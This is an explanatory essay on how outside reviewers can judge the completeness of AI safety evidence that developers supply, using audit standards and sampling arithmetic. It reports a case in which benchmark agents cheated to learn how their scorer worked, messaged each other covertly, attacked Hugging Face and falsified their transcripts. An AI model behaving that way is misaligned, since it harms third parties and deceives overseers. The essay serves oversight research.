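# Judging safety evidence supplied by the organisation under review

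## What audit evidence is and how an organisation can shape it

In an audit of financial statements, an accountant from outside the company examines its accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Auditors see little of the business directly, such as goods leaving the warehouse or a customer agreeing a price. They work from records (ledgers, invoices, contracts, bank statements, minutes) and from managers' answers to their questions. Most of that material comes from the company, whose managers care how the audit turns out, and the profession has developed rules on how far to trust it and how to test it.

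People who examine the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) from outside the companies that make it are in much the same position. The developer, the company that builds and trains an AI model, runs most of the tests, keeps the records and decides which records to release. A reviewer is anyone outside an organisation who examines its claims, and an auditor is a reviewer who carries out financial or statutory audits. Supplied evidence is evidence that reaches a reviewer through the organisation under review, whoever created it. For example, a bank's letter is supplied evidence if the company forwards it, but not if the bank sends it straight to the auditor.

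### Assertions and the evidence for them

Managers who list "inventory: $4 million" on a balance sheet are claiming that the goods exist, that the company owns them, that they are worth about $4 million, and that the figure leaves out no other stock. Auditors call such claims assertions, whether managers state them or only imply them. They collect evidence for each assertion separately, because a visit to the warehouse can show whether the goods exist but not who owns them.

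In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the audits of public companies, and *AS 1105* is its standard on audit evidence. It lists five classes of assertion: existence or occurrence (the assets exist and the transactions happened), completeness (nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing), valuation or allocation (the amounts are right), rights and obligations (the assets and debts are the company's own), and presentation and disclosure (the statements classify and describe items properly). Auditors may use a different list if it lets them identify the ways the accounts could be wrong.

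The idea applies fairly easily to AI. "Our log lists every serious incident since January" is an assertion about completeness. "The model refused all 200 dangerous requests" is an assertion about occurrence, but it is also implicitly about completeness, since a reader will assume that no requests were left out. A company that wants to look richer than it is may invent sales or leave out debts. A developer that wants its model to look safe has less need to invent evidence, because it gains most by leaving out bad results. Completeness therefore probably matters more in a safety review than its place as one of five classes of assertion suggests.

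The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion, whether that information supports or contradicts management's assertions.

### Quantity and quality

Auditors need "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the measure of the evidence's quantity, and appropriateness is the measure of its quality, which requires both relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a material error in the accounts is higher, and less when the evidence is of better quality.

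An auditor needs less evidence when its quality is higher, but under paragraph .05 of AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose that customers dispute 20% of a company's invoices, but the accounts department keeps most of the disputed ones in a separate folder, so only 5% of those in the main file are disputed. An auditor who draws 100 invoices at random from the main file will find about 5% in dispute, give or take 4 percentage points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so drawing 10,000 invoices narrows that margin to 0.4 points. The estimate will still be about 15 points too low, because a larger sample from the main file does nothing to correct the error caused by the filing. Evidence of another type, such as letters from the customers, would help.

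Evidence is relevant when it bears on the particular assertion being tested. Its relevance depends on the design and timing of the test and on the level of detail in the information. Design includes direction, because a test that can catch an overstatement may be useless for finding an understatement. If an auditor suspects that a company owes its suppliers more than it admits, checking the debts on the company's list will not reveal any that were left out. Later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements would be relevant.

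Timing also matters in AI, because a developer may keep changing a model after the test. A result for last month's version may be reliable but only loosely relevant to the version released to the public.

### The ranking of sources

Reliability is how far an auditor can trust the evidence, given its nature, its source and the circumstances in which the auditor got it. In paragraph .08 of AS 1105 the PCAOB sets out four comparisons that hold "in general":

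- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that the auditor obtains indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than photocopies, scans or other conversions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion and upkeep of the documents.
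- Information that the company produces is more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective.

Controls are the procedures and software settings that prevent or catch errors, such as a system that stops one employee from both entering a payment and approving it. The PCAOB says that electronic information a company received from outside and passed to the auditor is also more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective. Such a file could have been changed during a month on the company's server, even though it came from outside. For information that the company produced, the auditor must also test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them.

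These are only comparisons, and they can conflict. The word "knowledgeable" matters because an outsider may be entirely independent but still a poor source if they barely understand the business. A source may also be less independent than it appears, such as an outside valuer whom the company hired and can influence through fees or a contract. If a third party provides evidence with restrictions or disclaimers, the PCAOB wants the auditor to evaluate how these affect its reliability.

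### The international standard and its revision

Many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing, of which ISA 500 covers evidence. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) adopted the current text, with some local wording, as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). It is close to the American standard. The ranking of sources is nearly the same, except that it also ranks written evidence as more reliable than oral, so minutes written at the time count for more than someone's later account of the meeting. The rule on quantity is slightly softer, since more evidence "may not" compensate for poor quality. Under the international text, missing information can sometimes be evidence too. If management refuses to provide a written representation (a signed statement to the auditor that certain things are true), the auditor can use the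 refusal itself in reaching a conclusion.

On 5 August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), published draft revisions of ISA 500 and two related standards for comment, with replies due by 15 December 2026. The board had approved the drafts unanimously in June, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The board expects to allow at least 18 months after that before they apply, so they would take effect around the middle of 2029.

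The main change on reliability is that auditors, who now have to "consider" the relevance and reliability of information, would have to "evaluate" both under the draft. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, summarises the proposal. Auditors would look at where the information came from and at one or more of five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. They would choose the attributes that matter for the purpose of the particular test, but for information the company itself produced, they would have to include accuracy and completeness, as they do today. They would then have to get evidence about reliability, either by testing the controls that protect the information or by some other procedure. They would still not have to consider the authenticity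 of every record.

This reflects a change in what counts as evidence. In the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The AUASB (2026) calls this the "input-output model" in a March 2026 paper on an earlier version of the draft. Documents from the company, however many, are only information until the auditor tests them. That seems the right way for a reviewer of AI to think about documents from a developer, too.

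Auditors must currently carry out some substantive procedures (tests that look for errors in the figures themselves) on every material class of transactions, balance and disclosure, however low the risk. The IAASB package proposes to drop that requirement and, in narrow circumstances, to let auditors respond to a risk by testing controls alone. Staff of the AUASB warned in March that this may be problematic, because risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail. They noted that the PCAOB still requires substantive tests of material assertions even at low risk. The disagreement is over how far testing controls can replace testing the figures directly. Auditors have long experience of how accounting controls fail, but nobody has comparable experience of the software AI developers use to run tests and log incidents, so a reviewer of AI safety evidence has more reason to share the AUASB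 staff's concern.

### Producing, selecting, editing and screening

An organisation can shape evidence at four points before it reaches the reviewer. Suppose a developer, Larch, has invited an outside reviewer to examine how its model behaves when controlling a computer.

Larch shapes the evidence first by producing it. Its staff design the test, run it and record the results. They count a run as a failure only if the model completes a harmful task, because that rule is easy to apply. They therefore record a pass when the model attempts a harmful task but a software error stops it.

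Selection means choosing which existing evidence the reviewer receives. Larch has 400 transcripts (records of what the model did in each run) and sends 60. An engineer took the latest 60 because the older files are in a format that the reviewer's software cannot open. Larch had reworded the model's instructions between the older runs and the latest 60, and most of the bad runs are among the older files.

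Editing means changing, summarising or cutting a record before the reviewer gets it. The transcripts run to thousands of lines, so an employee writes a script that keeps the model's actions and drops its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. In several runs, the dropped text included a remark that the situation was probably a test. The reviewer sees good behaviour and cannot tell that the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

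Screening means deciding what the reviewer may see, ask about or publish. The contract allows Larch's lawyers to read the reviewer's report before publication. They strike out a paragraph that describes a weakness criminals could exploit and also gives the reviewer's main reason for doubt.

The reviewer reached the wrong conclusion even though everyone at Larch had an ordinary reason for what they did. Real developers have good reasons like these, as well as worse ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most capable AI systems, accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and some developers withhold details of how a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also describes a structural conflict of interest, in which a company competing for speed and market position has to judge whether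 its own product is too risky to release, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. When a file is missing, a reviewer usually cannot tell whether legitimate confidentiality or this conflict of interest explains its absence. The motive affects how far the reviewer should trust everything else from the same source, but it does not change how much evidence is missing.

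The five attributes in the draft ISA 500 are better suited to detecting some kinds of shaping than others. Editing falls under accuracy and authenticity, and selection falls under completeness and bias. Biased production is harder to detect, since Larch's results could be complete, authentic and correctly added up under a scoring rule that hides the problem. Screening fits the list worst, because the attributes describe information the auditor has, and screening may keep the reviewer from getting information or from telling anyone about it.

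### What AI developers hand over, and to whom

Developers give reviewers several kinds of evidence. Evaluation results are the scores from safety evaluations, which test for capabilities and tendencies relevant to possible harm. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, and it typically summarises many of these results. A risk report contains more argument than a system card, setting out how large the developer thinks the dangers are and why it believes its safeguards are adequate. Incident logs list things that went wrong in testing or in use. Transcripts record single runs of a model, including its actions, the outputs it received and sometimes its reasoning. Questionnaire answers are written replies from the developer's staff to a reviewer's questions.

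The auditors' ranking already distinguishes between these forms. A full transcript straight from the machine that ran the test is something like an original document. A percentage in a system card is several conversions away from one, since people chose the test, scored the runs and decided how to summarise them. Answers to questionnaires resemble what auditors call inquiry, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry of company staff, by itself, as enough evidence for an assertion. However, all six forms are supplied evidence, and even an excellent transcript of one run may not show how many other runs there were.

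Some reviewers are government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, that testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Other reviewers include academics and independent research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Investors, insurers and business customers also examine developers' claims, often relying only on what the developers publish.

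Most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access, Brundage and colleagues report, it typically does so under a bespoke contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Auditors rank sources higher when they are independent and knowledgeable, but in AI one person is seldom both. The developer's own staff know the system well but have a stake in the answer, while outsiders with no such stake often lack the access they would need to judge the risk.

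Most of these reviews are voluntary, unlike statutory audits, in which the law requires the company to submit to examination and the auditor works to standards the company did not write. A developer that agrees to one review can usually decline the next. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for such work as nascent, and their proposals include a body modelled on the PCAOB to hold reviewers to account. Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have first-hand knowledge of the practice but also stand to gain from its growth.

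They grade outside reviews on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels the reviewer relies more on what the company provides, and a reviewer could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the best current practice reaches level 1, and that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons.

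## Checking whether anything was left out

Larch's reviewer could read all 60 transcripts carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because most of the bad runs are among the 340 that Larch did not hand over. Auditors face the same problem whenever a company gives them a list. Paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's AS 1105 requires them to test the accuracy and completeness of such information, or the controls over them, and to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

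Accuracy is usually easier to test than completeness. The auditor picks an entry from the list, such as a $12,000 invoice, and compares it with the contract and the delivery note. A test of completeness has to start from a source outside the list, as it did with the unlisted debts to suppliers.

### Starting from another set of records

Tracing means following items from one set of records into another to test whether the second set is complete. Suppose Larch rents its computers, and the rental company's bill lists 400 runs. The reviewer draws 20 runs at random from the bill and looks for each one among the transcripts Larch sent. Larch sent transcripts for 60 of the 400 runs, or 15%, so the reviewer should find about three of the 20, and will then know that most of the transcripts were left out.

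If the reviewer instead drew 20 of the supplied transcripts and looked for them on the bill, all 20 would be there. The result would be the same if Larch had sent 390 transcripts, or only 25. Checking the supplied transcripts against the bill can expose one that somebody invented or copied twice, but it can't show how many are missing.

The starting records must cover the items in question and must not have passed through the same filter as the supplied set. If the engineer who sent the latest 60 transcripts also wrote the list of runs by copying the file names in that folder, the reviewer would find every item on the list but couldn't tell whether other runs had been left out. Records that someone keeps for another purpose are often best. A rental company, for example, lists each run so that it can charge for it, whether or not the model behaved well.

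The other route that paragraph .10 allows is testing the controls. Larch's software might give each run a serial number at launch and prevent staff from deleting any. A reviewer could look for gaps in the numbers, try to delete a run, and start a few runs to see whether they all appear. If the controls work, the reviewer has a register to trace from. The reviewer still needs to do the tracing, because Larch could keep a complete register and send an incomplete set.

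### How many items to trace

If a share *m* of the items in the starting records is missing from the supplied set, the chance that *n* items drawn at random from those records all appear in the supplied set is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With 5% missing, that chance is 4.8% for 59 items. A reviewer who traces 59 randomly drawn items and finds them all can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 5% is missing. With 58 items the chance is 5.1%, which falls just short of the usual 95% standard.

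The test still works if the sample contains one miss, but the result is less reassuring. The chance of at most one miss is (1 − *m*)^*n* + *nm*(1 − *m*)^(*n* − 1), and setting this to 5% gives the larger samples in the last column below.

| To show, with 95% confidence, that less than this share is missing | Items to trace if all turn up | Items to trace if one does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
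| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers assume that the draws are random, the starting records hold far more items than the sample, and the searcher makes no mistakes. They also give every item equal weight. A developer that leaves the worst two of its 40 serious incidents out of its log has omitted 5% of the incidents, but perhaps most of the important evidence.

With only 40 incidents, there is no reason to sample. Paragraph .24 of the American standard describes three situations in which an auditor might examine every item: when a few large items make up the whole, when the risk is significant and other methods don't give enough evidence, and when software can apply the test to everything, as it often can with transcripts.

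### Who chooses the items

An auditor who doesn't examine everything can either take a representative sample or pick specific items. The PCAOB allows the auditor to pick, for example, every transaction above a certain amount, items that look suspicious or have a history of error, or items that help explain how the business works. But under paragraph .27 this is not sampling, and the auditor cannot project the results to the rest of the items.

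Hand-picked items differ from the rest in whatever way led someone to pick them, and the difference can make the organisation look worse as well as better. If a developer searches its records for signs of a break-in and sends a reviewer everything it finds, nearly all of those transcripts will show a break-in. A reviewer who assumed the same rate across all the developer's runs would greatly overstate the problem. When the organisation picks the items, the reviewer may not know whether they overstate or understate the problem.

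The audits of China Evergrande Group, a property developer now in liquidation, went wrong partly in this way. Evergrande reported revenue of more than RMB507 billion for 2020, and its finished and unfinished buildings made up about 61% of its reported assets. It could properly record a sale only once the property was finished and ready to hand over, so its auditors visited building sites to check. PwC's Hong Kong firm signed the group audits for 2019 and 2020 and relied heavily on work by another office in the PwC network.

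In April 2026 Hong Kong's audit regulator, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC, 2026), announced its findings on those audits. The auditors had let Evergrande's management replace sites it did not want inspected, and had even asked management to choose the sites itself.

Suppose a company lists 100 building projects as finished when 40 are not. An auditor who visits 10 at random has less than a 1 in 200 chance of seeing only finished buildings. If management may replace any site it dislikes, it can ensure that the auditor sees 10 finished buildings every time, and the visits show only that management can find 10 good sites.

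When an organisation asks an auditor to swap one site for another, the request is also evidence, because the auditor learns which site to visit next. An AI developer may have a good reason to ask a reviewer to replace a transcript, such as a broken test environment. The reviewer can accept the reason and still count the item as a miss. If three of 59 sampled items are swapped and all the others are found, the upper bound on the share of missing items rises from 5% to about 13%.

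Better sampling alone would probably not have fixed the Evergrande audits. The AFRC also found that the auditors visited buildings the company had recorded as complete, saw that they were still under construction, and disregarded this. More than 80% of the revenue credited to the partner in charge came from work for Evergrande's group. The regulator fined PwC HK$300 million, fined two former partners HK$5 million each, and barred the firm for six months from taking on listed companies or other public interest entities as new clients.

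Mainland regulators had already punished PwC's mainland firm, PwC Zhong Tian, in September 2024 for its audit of Hengda Real Estate, which International Accounting Bulletin describes as Evergrande's flagship unit there. According to Global Times' *China fines PwC over illegal audit services for Evergrande* (2024), the China Securities Regulatory Commission found that 88% of the auditors' records of site observations did not match what they had done. Most of the projects that the auditors had judged ready for delivery were unfinished or undelivered, and some were vacant land. As the newspaper reports them, these findings concern false records of visits, while the evidence that the client influenced the choice of sites comes from Hong Kong.

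### The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how a reviewer can test whether AI safety evidence is complete, and how much work that takes. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

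OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a store of software packages, and one agent found that it could leave messages there as folder names. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to try to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to reconstruct these events. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could ask for data and question OpenAI's researchers, but could not look through the company's systems themselves.

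OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board, with about 150,000 entries. They asked for more, and before the visit ended OpenAI had added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of 1.2 million entries from the board, though the copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had put the data together or how complete it was.

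On 3 August the reviewers proposed a broader set of data that would give them more assurance. They also offered to continue with the data they had if they could state its limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue, explaining that collecting everything would take substantially longer.

During the second visit, OpenAI told the reviewers how it had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts they now held. Its staff had searched for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. In auditing terms, these transcripts were specific items, chosen for good reasons, and the reviewers could not generalise from them to the whole attack. Without a test, the reviewers might well have assumed that the search had found nearly every agent that took part, because it looked for signs of the intrusion itself.

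### Tracing the messages

Wijk and colleagues also used the message board to check for missing transcripts. An agent wrote each message, so the transcript of that agent's run should contain the action that posted it. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and tried to trace each one to its author. They judged that 15 of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and for those 15 they found only three authors in the set of transcripts.

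Three out of 15 is 20%, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more closely and found authors for six of the 15, or 40%, with an interval from about 16% to 68%. A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling but not for matches the searcher misses, and here missed matches were about as large a source of error as chance.

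The small sample was enough to show that something was wrong. If the set had held 95% of the authors, the chance of finding nine or more missing in a sample of 15 would have been less than one in a hundred million. A reviewer can detect a large gap with a small sample, but needs many more items to measure the gap or to show that only a small one remains.

OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to transcripts in the set, with a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way. The true share is probably a little higher, because the search missed some authors. OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, which means the reviewers had been working with less than a third of the agent activity behind the attack.

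In their second report, sent to OpenAI on 7 August, they warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back to address that limitation. They sent a new list of the data they would need to check whether anything was missing, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it.

### A search that the reviewers could evaluate

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with one simple rule. It selected every ExploitGym run by either of two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters that began the agents' messages. Of these transcripts, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Some were also in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

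A rule like this is much easier to evaluate than a list of intrusion signs, because a reviewer can work out from its wording what it would miss, such as an agent that took part without using the board, or a run outside those dates. Going by the totals, the new search did not return roughly 100 of the earlier transcripts, so the two searches were finding somewhat different sets of transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages and repeated the tracing. They found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. For six more they found a clear or likely author but not the action, and for one they found no author. (Their detailed breakdown lists seven in the middle group, which would make 101 messages. They may have counted one twice, since a message from a background script that outlived its transcript fits two of their categories.)

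They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. Their sample had one miss in 100, which gives a best estimate of 1% for the missing share and a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 4.7%. The sample alone therefore supports a slightly more cautious claim, that coverage was a little over 95%. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so if 4.7% came from agents outside the set, nearly 3,000 messages would be missing.

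The middle group shows that an agent's transcript can omit some of what the agent did. Three of the messages were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after the transcript stopped. Two were sent during a period whose record was erased when the agent's container, the closed software environment in which it works, was reset to an earlier state. Both came from the same agent, which noted in its chain of thought that it did not remember sending them.

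Wijk and colleagues therefore give a lower figure for activity than for agents. They believe the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. A separate calculation based on the timing of the resets suggested that resets alone had removed 3% to 4%. If a reviewer counts only the 93 exact matches as found, the upper bound on missing activity is about 13%.

### When the records lack detail

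Another test in paragraph .10 is whether the information is precise and detailed enough, and the transcripts fell short here too. They included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to recover them. Without them, the reviewers could not tell who had copied an idea from whom, or whether an agent had joined the attack early or late.

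Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action happened from clues in the transcripts. The transcripts sometimes showed the real time, for example when an agent ran a command that prints the date. They spaced the actions evenly between these known times. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the real time.

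The test made the method look more accurate than a test on all actions would have, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. As an additional check, the reviewers asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, which was far less work for OpenAI than providing a complete set. The reviewers' estimates for those actions were right to within a few minutes.

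### What tracing could miss

OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board they were compared with. If its staff had removed the same agents from both, every remaining message could still have been traced to an author. This seems unlikely, because the two records came from different systems and someone would have had to find and remove thousands of matching entries. The first test also went against OpenAI's own selection, and OpenAI confirmed the result. Still, tracing is much better at ruling out careless selection than careful concealment.

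The copy came from only one part of the package store, which held about 20 million entries. The reviewers worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", and an OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest, which did not look like deliberate messages. OpenAI estimates that this part of the store held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the package store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. Agents also communicated elsewhere, for instance by passing files through outside services.

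Drawing messages at random also favours agents that wrote many of them. The average agent wrote about 50 messages. If 50 agents had written one message each and all 50 were missing from the transcripts, a random sample of 100 messages would have had only about an 8% chance of including one of theirs. An agent that read the board but never wrote to it could not have been sampled. The search rule should have caught such agents, because the board's location would appear in their transcripts, but the tracing test provides no evidence that it did.

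The two rounds of tracing also measured slightly different things. The roughly 30% figure covers messages about the attack, while the result of 99 authors out of 100 covers messages on any subject. If about 15 messages in the final sample concerned the attack, as in the earlier one, then up to 18% of attack messages could still have come from agents outside the set, even if all 15 came from agents inside it. Nothing suggests a gap of that size, and there is no obvious reason the new search would miss attackers in particular. Still, a reviewer who cares most about the attack should sample enough attack messages to test them separately.

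A set of transcripts that is complete for one question may be useless for another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and the transcripts cover only those that found the board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 board users, or nearly 60%, joined the attack. Those 700 are at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. Either figure could be correct in a report, as long as the report also identifies the group that the figure describes.

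### What the larger set changed

The figure of 700 attackers came from the larger set of about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to search all of them for agents that had attacked Hugging Face or helped to do so. A search of only 285 transcripts could have found at most 285 attackers, and paragraph .27 explains why scaling up that count would not have worked.

The larger set also let the reviewers correct a mistake in their earlier report. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. Once they could match nearly any message to its author, they learned that it was a name, usually that of one agent with an unusually large budget. This agent directed much of the research into cheating, and the reviewers estimate that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

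After the second visit, the reviewers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With nearly every message's author identified, they could see who had written and read which messages, sort the messages by project, and follow a project from one agent to the next. For example, they could show how an agent's idea for spying on the scorer faded after a day, then revived when the agent with the large budget assigned others to it.

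During the third visit, they also discovered at least 96 cases in which agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The fuller data may explain only part of this discovery, since a reviewer with the right records can still miss something by not looking for it. The reviewers had also added a search for tampering after an earlier search for deception failed to pick it up.

Some findings still rest on the older, smaller set. To check whether agents knew they were acting outside their task, the reviewers examined between 10 and 30 transcripts, often drawn at random from the 285, and found that agents often acknowledged it. This is good evidence that the behaviour occurred and was common among those 285. It is less certain how common it was among all 1,200 agents on the board, because the 285 were hand-picked and a random sample of them represents only that set. Wijk and colleagues tried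 to mark in footnotes which results they had not repeated on the fuller data, so a careful reader can give those results less weight.

The reviewers credit OpenAI for the improvement, saying its willingness to share broader data "greatly strengthened the scientific value of this report". They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they were wary of discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers in, which affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Readers may discount the praise a little for that reason, but OpenAI's conduct supports it. The company repeated a test that had gone badly for its selection, reported that the selection covered less than a third of the relevant activity, and then supplied four times as many transcripts.

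## Estimating how far selective reporting could have moved a result

Wijk and colleagues could measure the gap in OpenAI's transcripts because they had the message board to trace from. Many reviewers have no such record, but they can still calculate how a result would change under different assumptions about what the organisation left out, and judge whether a plausible amount of omission would change their conclusion.

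### The best of five batches

Suppose Larch's model deletes files it should keep in 2% of runs, and Larch tests it in batches of 50 runs. The chance that a batch contains no deletions is 0.98^50, or about 0.364, so a single batch will often miss the problem even if Larch reports it honestly. If Larch runs five batches and reports only the best one, the chance that it has a clean batch to report rises to 1 − (1 − 0.364)^5, or about 0.90. Its report of "50 runs, no deletions" would be true, and a reviewer who read all 50 transcripts would find nothing wrong with them.

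Selective reporting could happen at Larch without anyone planning it. An engineer runs a batch, sees a deletion, blames an ambiguous instruction, rewords it and tries again. If the rewording makes no difference, each new batch has the same chance of a deletion as the last. A team that keeps running batches until one has no deletions will need fewer than three on average.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much the reviewer should learn from the clean batch. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% probability that the model is unsafe, meaning that it deletes files in 2% of runs. A safe model would give a clean batch 95% of the time, which corresponds to about one deletion in every thousand runs. After one honest clean batch, the probability that the model is unsafe is

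0.20 × 0.36 / (0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 9%.

With the best of five, a safe model is almost certain to produce a clean batch and an unsafe one does so 90% of the time, so the probability is

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 1.00) ≈ 18%.

A single batch, reported whatever its result, cuts the reviewer's doubt by more than half, while the best of five batches barely changes it. A reviewer who mistakes the best of five for a single batch will estimate the risk at about half of what it should be.

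| Batches Larch ran | Chance that an unsafe model gives at least one clean batch | Probability that the model is unsafe, after Larch shows one clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 60% | 13% |
| 3 | 74% | 16% |
| 5 | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 20% |

If the reviewer doesn't know the number of batches, the answer lies between the values in the rows. A reviewer who thinks one batch and five batches equally likely should estimate about 14%. That is slightly generous to Larch, because a team is more likely to keep trying when its early batches go badly.

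The unreported batches matter far more than the reported one. If Larch had disclosed all five batches and all were clean, the probability that the model is unsafe would fall to about 0.2%. If only one were clean, it would rise above 99.9%.

A reviewer who cannot find out how many batches were run can ask for a larger batch, such as one of 200 runs. An unsafe model gets through 200 runs without a deletion 1.8% of the time, and at least one of five such batches is clean 8.5% of the time. Even if Larch reported only the best of five, a clean batch would lower the reviewer's probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 2%. Larch would have had to run 34 batches, or 6,800 runs, for a clean one to leave that probability above 10%. With batches of 50 runs, two would be enough. However, a safe model also fails the larger test more often, about 18% of the time, which gives an honest developer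 more reason to retry.

### When the number of missing runs is known

If the reviewer knows the total number of runs, the calculation is easier and needs no prior. Suppose Larch sends 60 of its 400 transcripts and none contains a deletion. The true rate could be as high as 85%, if every missing run contained one. If Larch had sent 390 transcripts with no deletions, the true rate could be at most 2.5%. In general, when a share *m* of the runs is missing, the true failure rate can exceed the rate in the supplied runs by at most *m*.

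The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, so the reviewer should also try milder assumptions. If the 340 missing runs failed 10% of the time, the overall rate would be 8.5%. The reviewer can then ask whether anything about those runs, such as older instructions, makes 10% believable.

If a reviewer traces 59 runs and finds none missing, almost 5% of all runs could still be missing. If the model fails in 2% of runs, all its failures could be among the missing runs. To rule this out, the reviewer must show that less than 2% are missing, which takes tracing 149 runs and finding none missing.

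### Whether silence means bad news

A reviewer could try to avoid these calculations by assuming the worst about anything a developer withholds. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, explained why this should make organisations disclose. Suppose each developer has a safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, which it can publish or withhold but cannot lie about. If reviewers assume that silent developers average 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

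The argument holds only if reviewers know that each developer has a score. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that it fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent organisation has anything to disclose. Suppose a quarter of the developers never ran the test. Unravelling then stops at a score of 33, and developers that scored lower stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no score, and would have averaged 50 if they had run the test. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The silent group therefore averages 33, and any developer with a lower score looks better by staying silent.

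Reviewers of AI are often in Dye's situation. When a system card omits a test for help with biological weapons, the developer may have got a bad result or may never have run the test. A reviewer can help resolve this by asking, "Did you run this test, on which versions, and how many times?" The developer knows whether it ran the test, even if it has no result to withhold, so a refusal to answer is worse news than the original omission. The developer could also lie, which the models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye all rule out.

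### When a selected sample is worth more than a random one

Selection doesn't always harm a reviewer who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares two samples of the same size, one drawn at random and one consisting of the highest results from a larger set. One of its examples is an exam in which students choose which questions to answer. The examiner knows that this choice flatters the students and can mark more strictly to compensate. The exam is still useful if the best answers distinguish strong students from weak ones.

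Whether selection leaves a reviewer with a less precise measurement depends on the shape of the noise, the random part of each result. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of five results is on average about 1.16 above the mean, and its standard deviation is about 0.67. A reviewer who knows that it is the best of five can subtract 1.16 and get a more precise measurement than one random result would give. If the noise is exponential with the same standard deviation, it has a long tail of unusually high results. The best of five then has a standard deviation of about 1.21, so it is less precise than one random result even after a similar correction.

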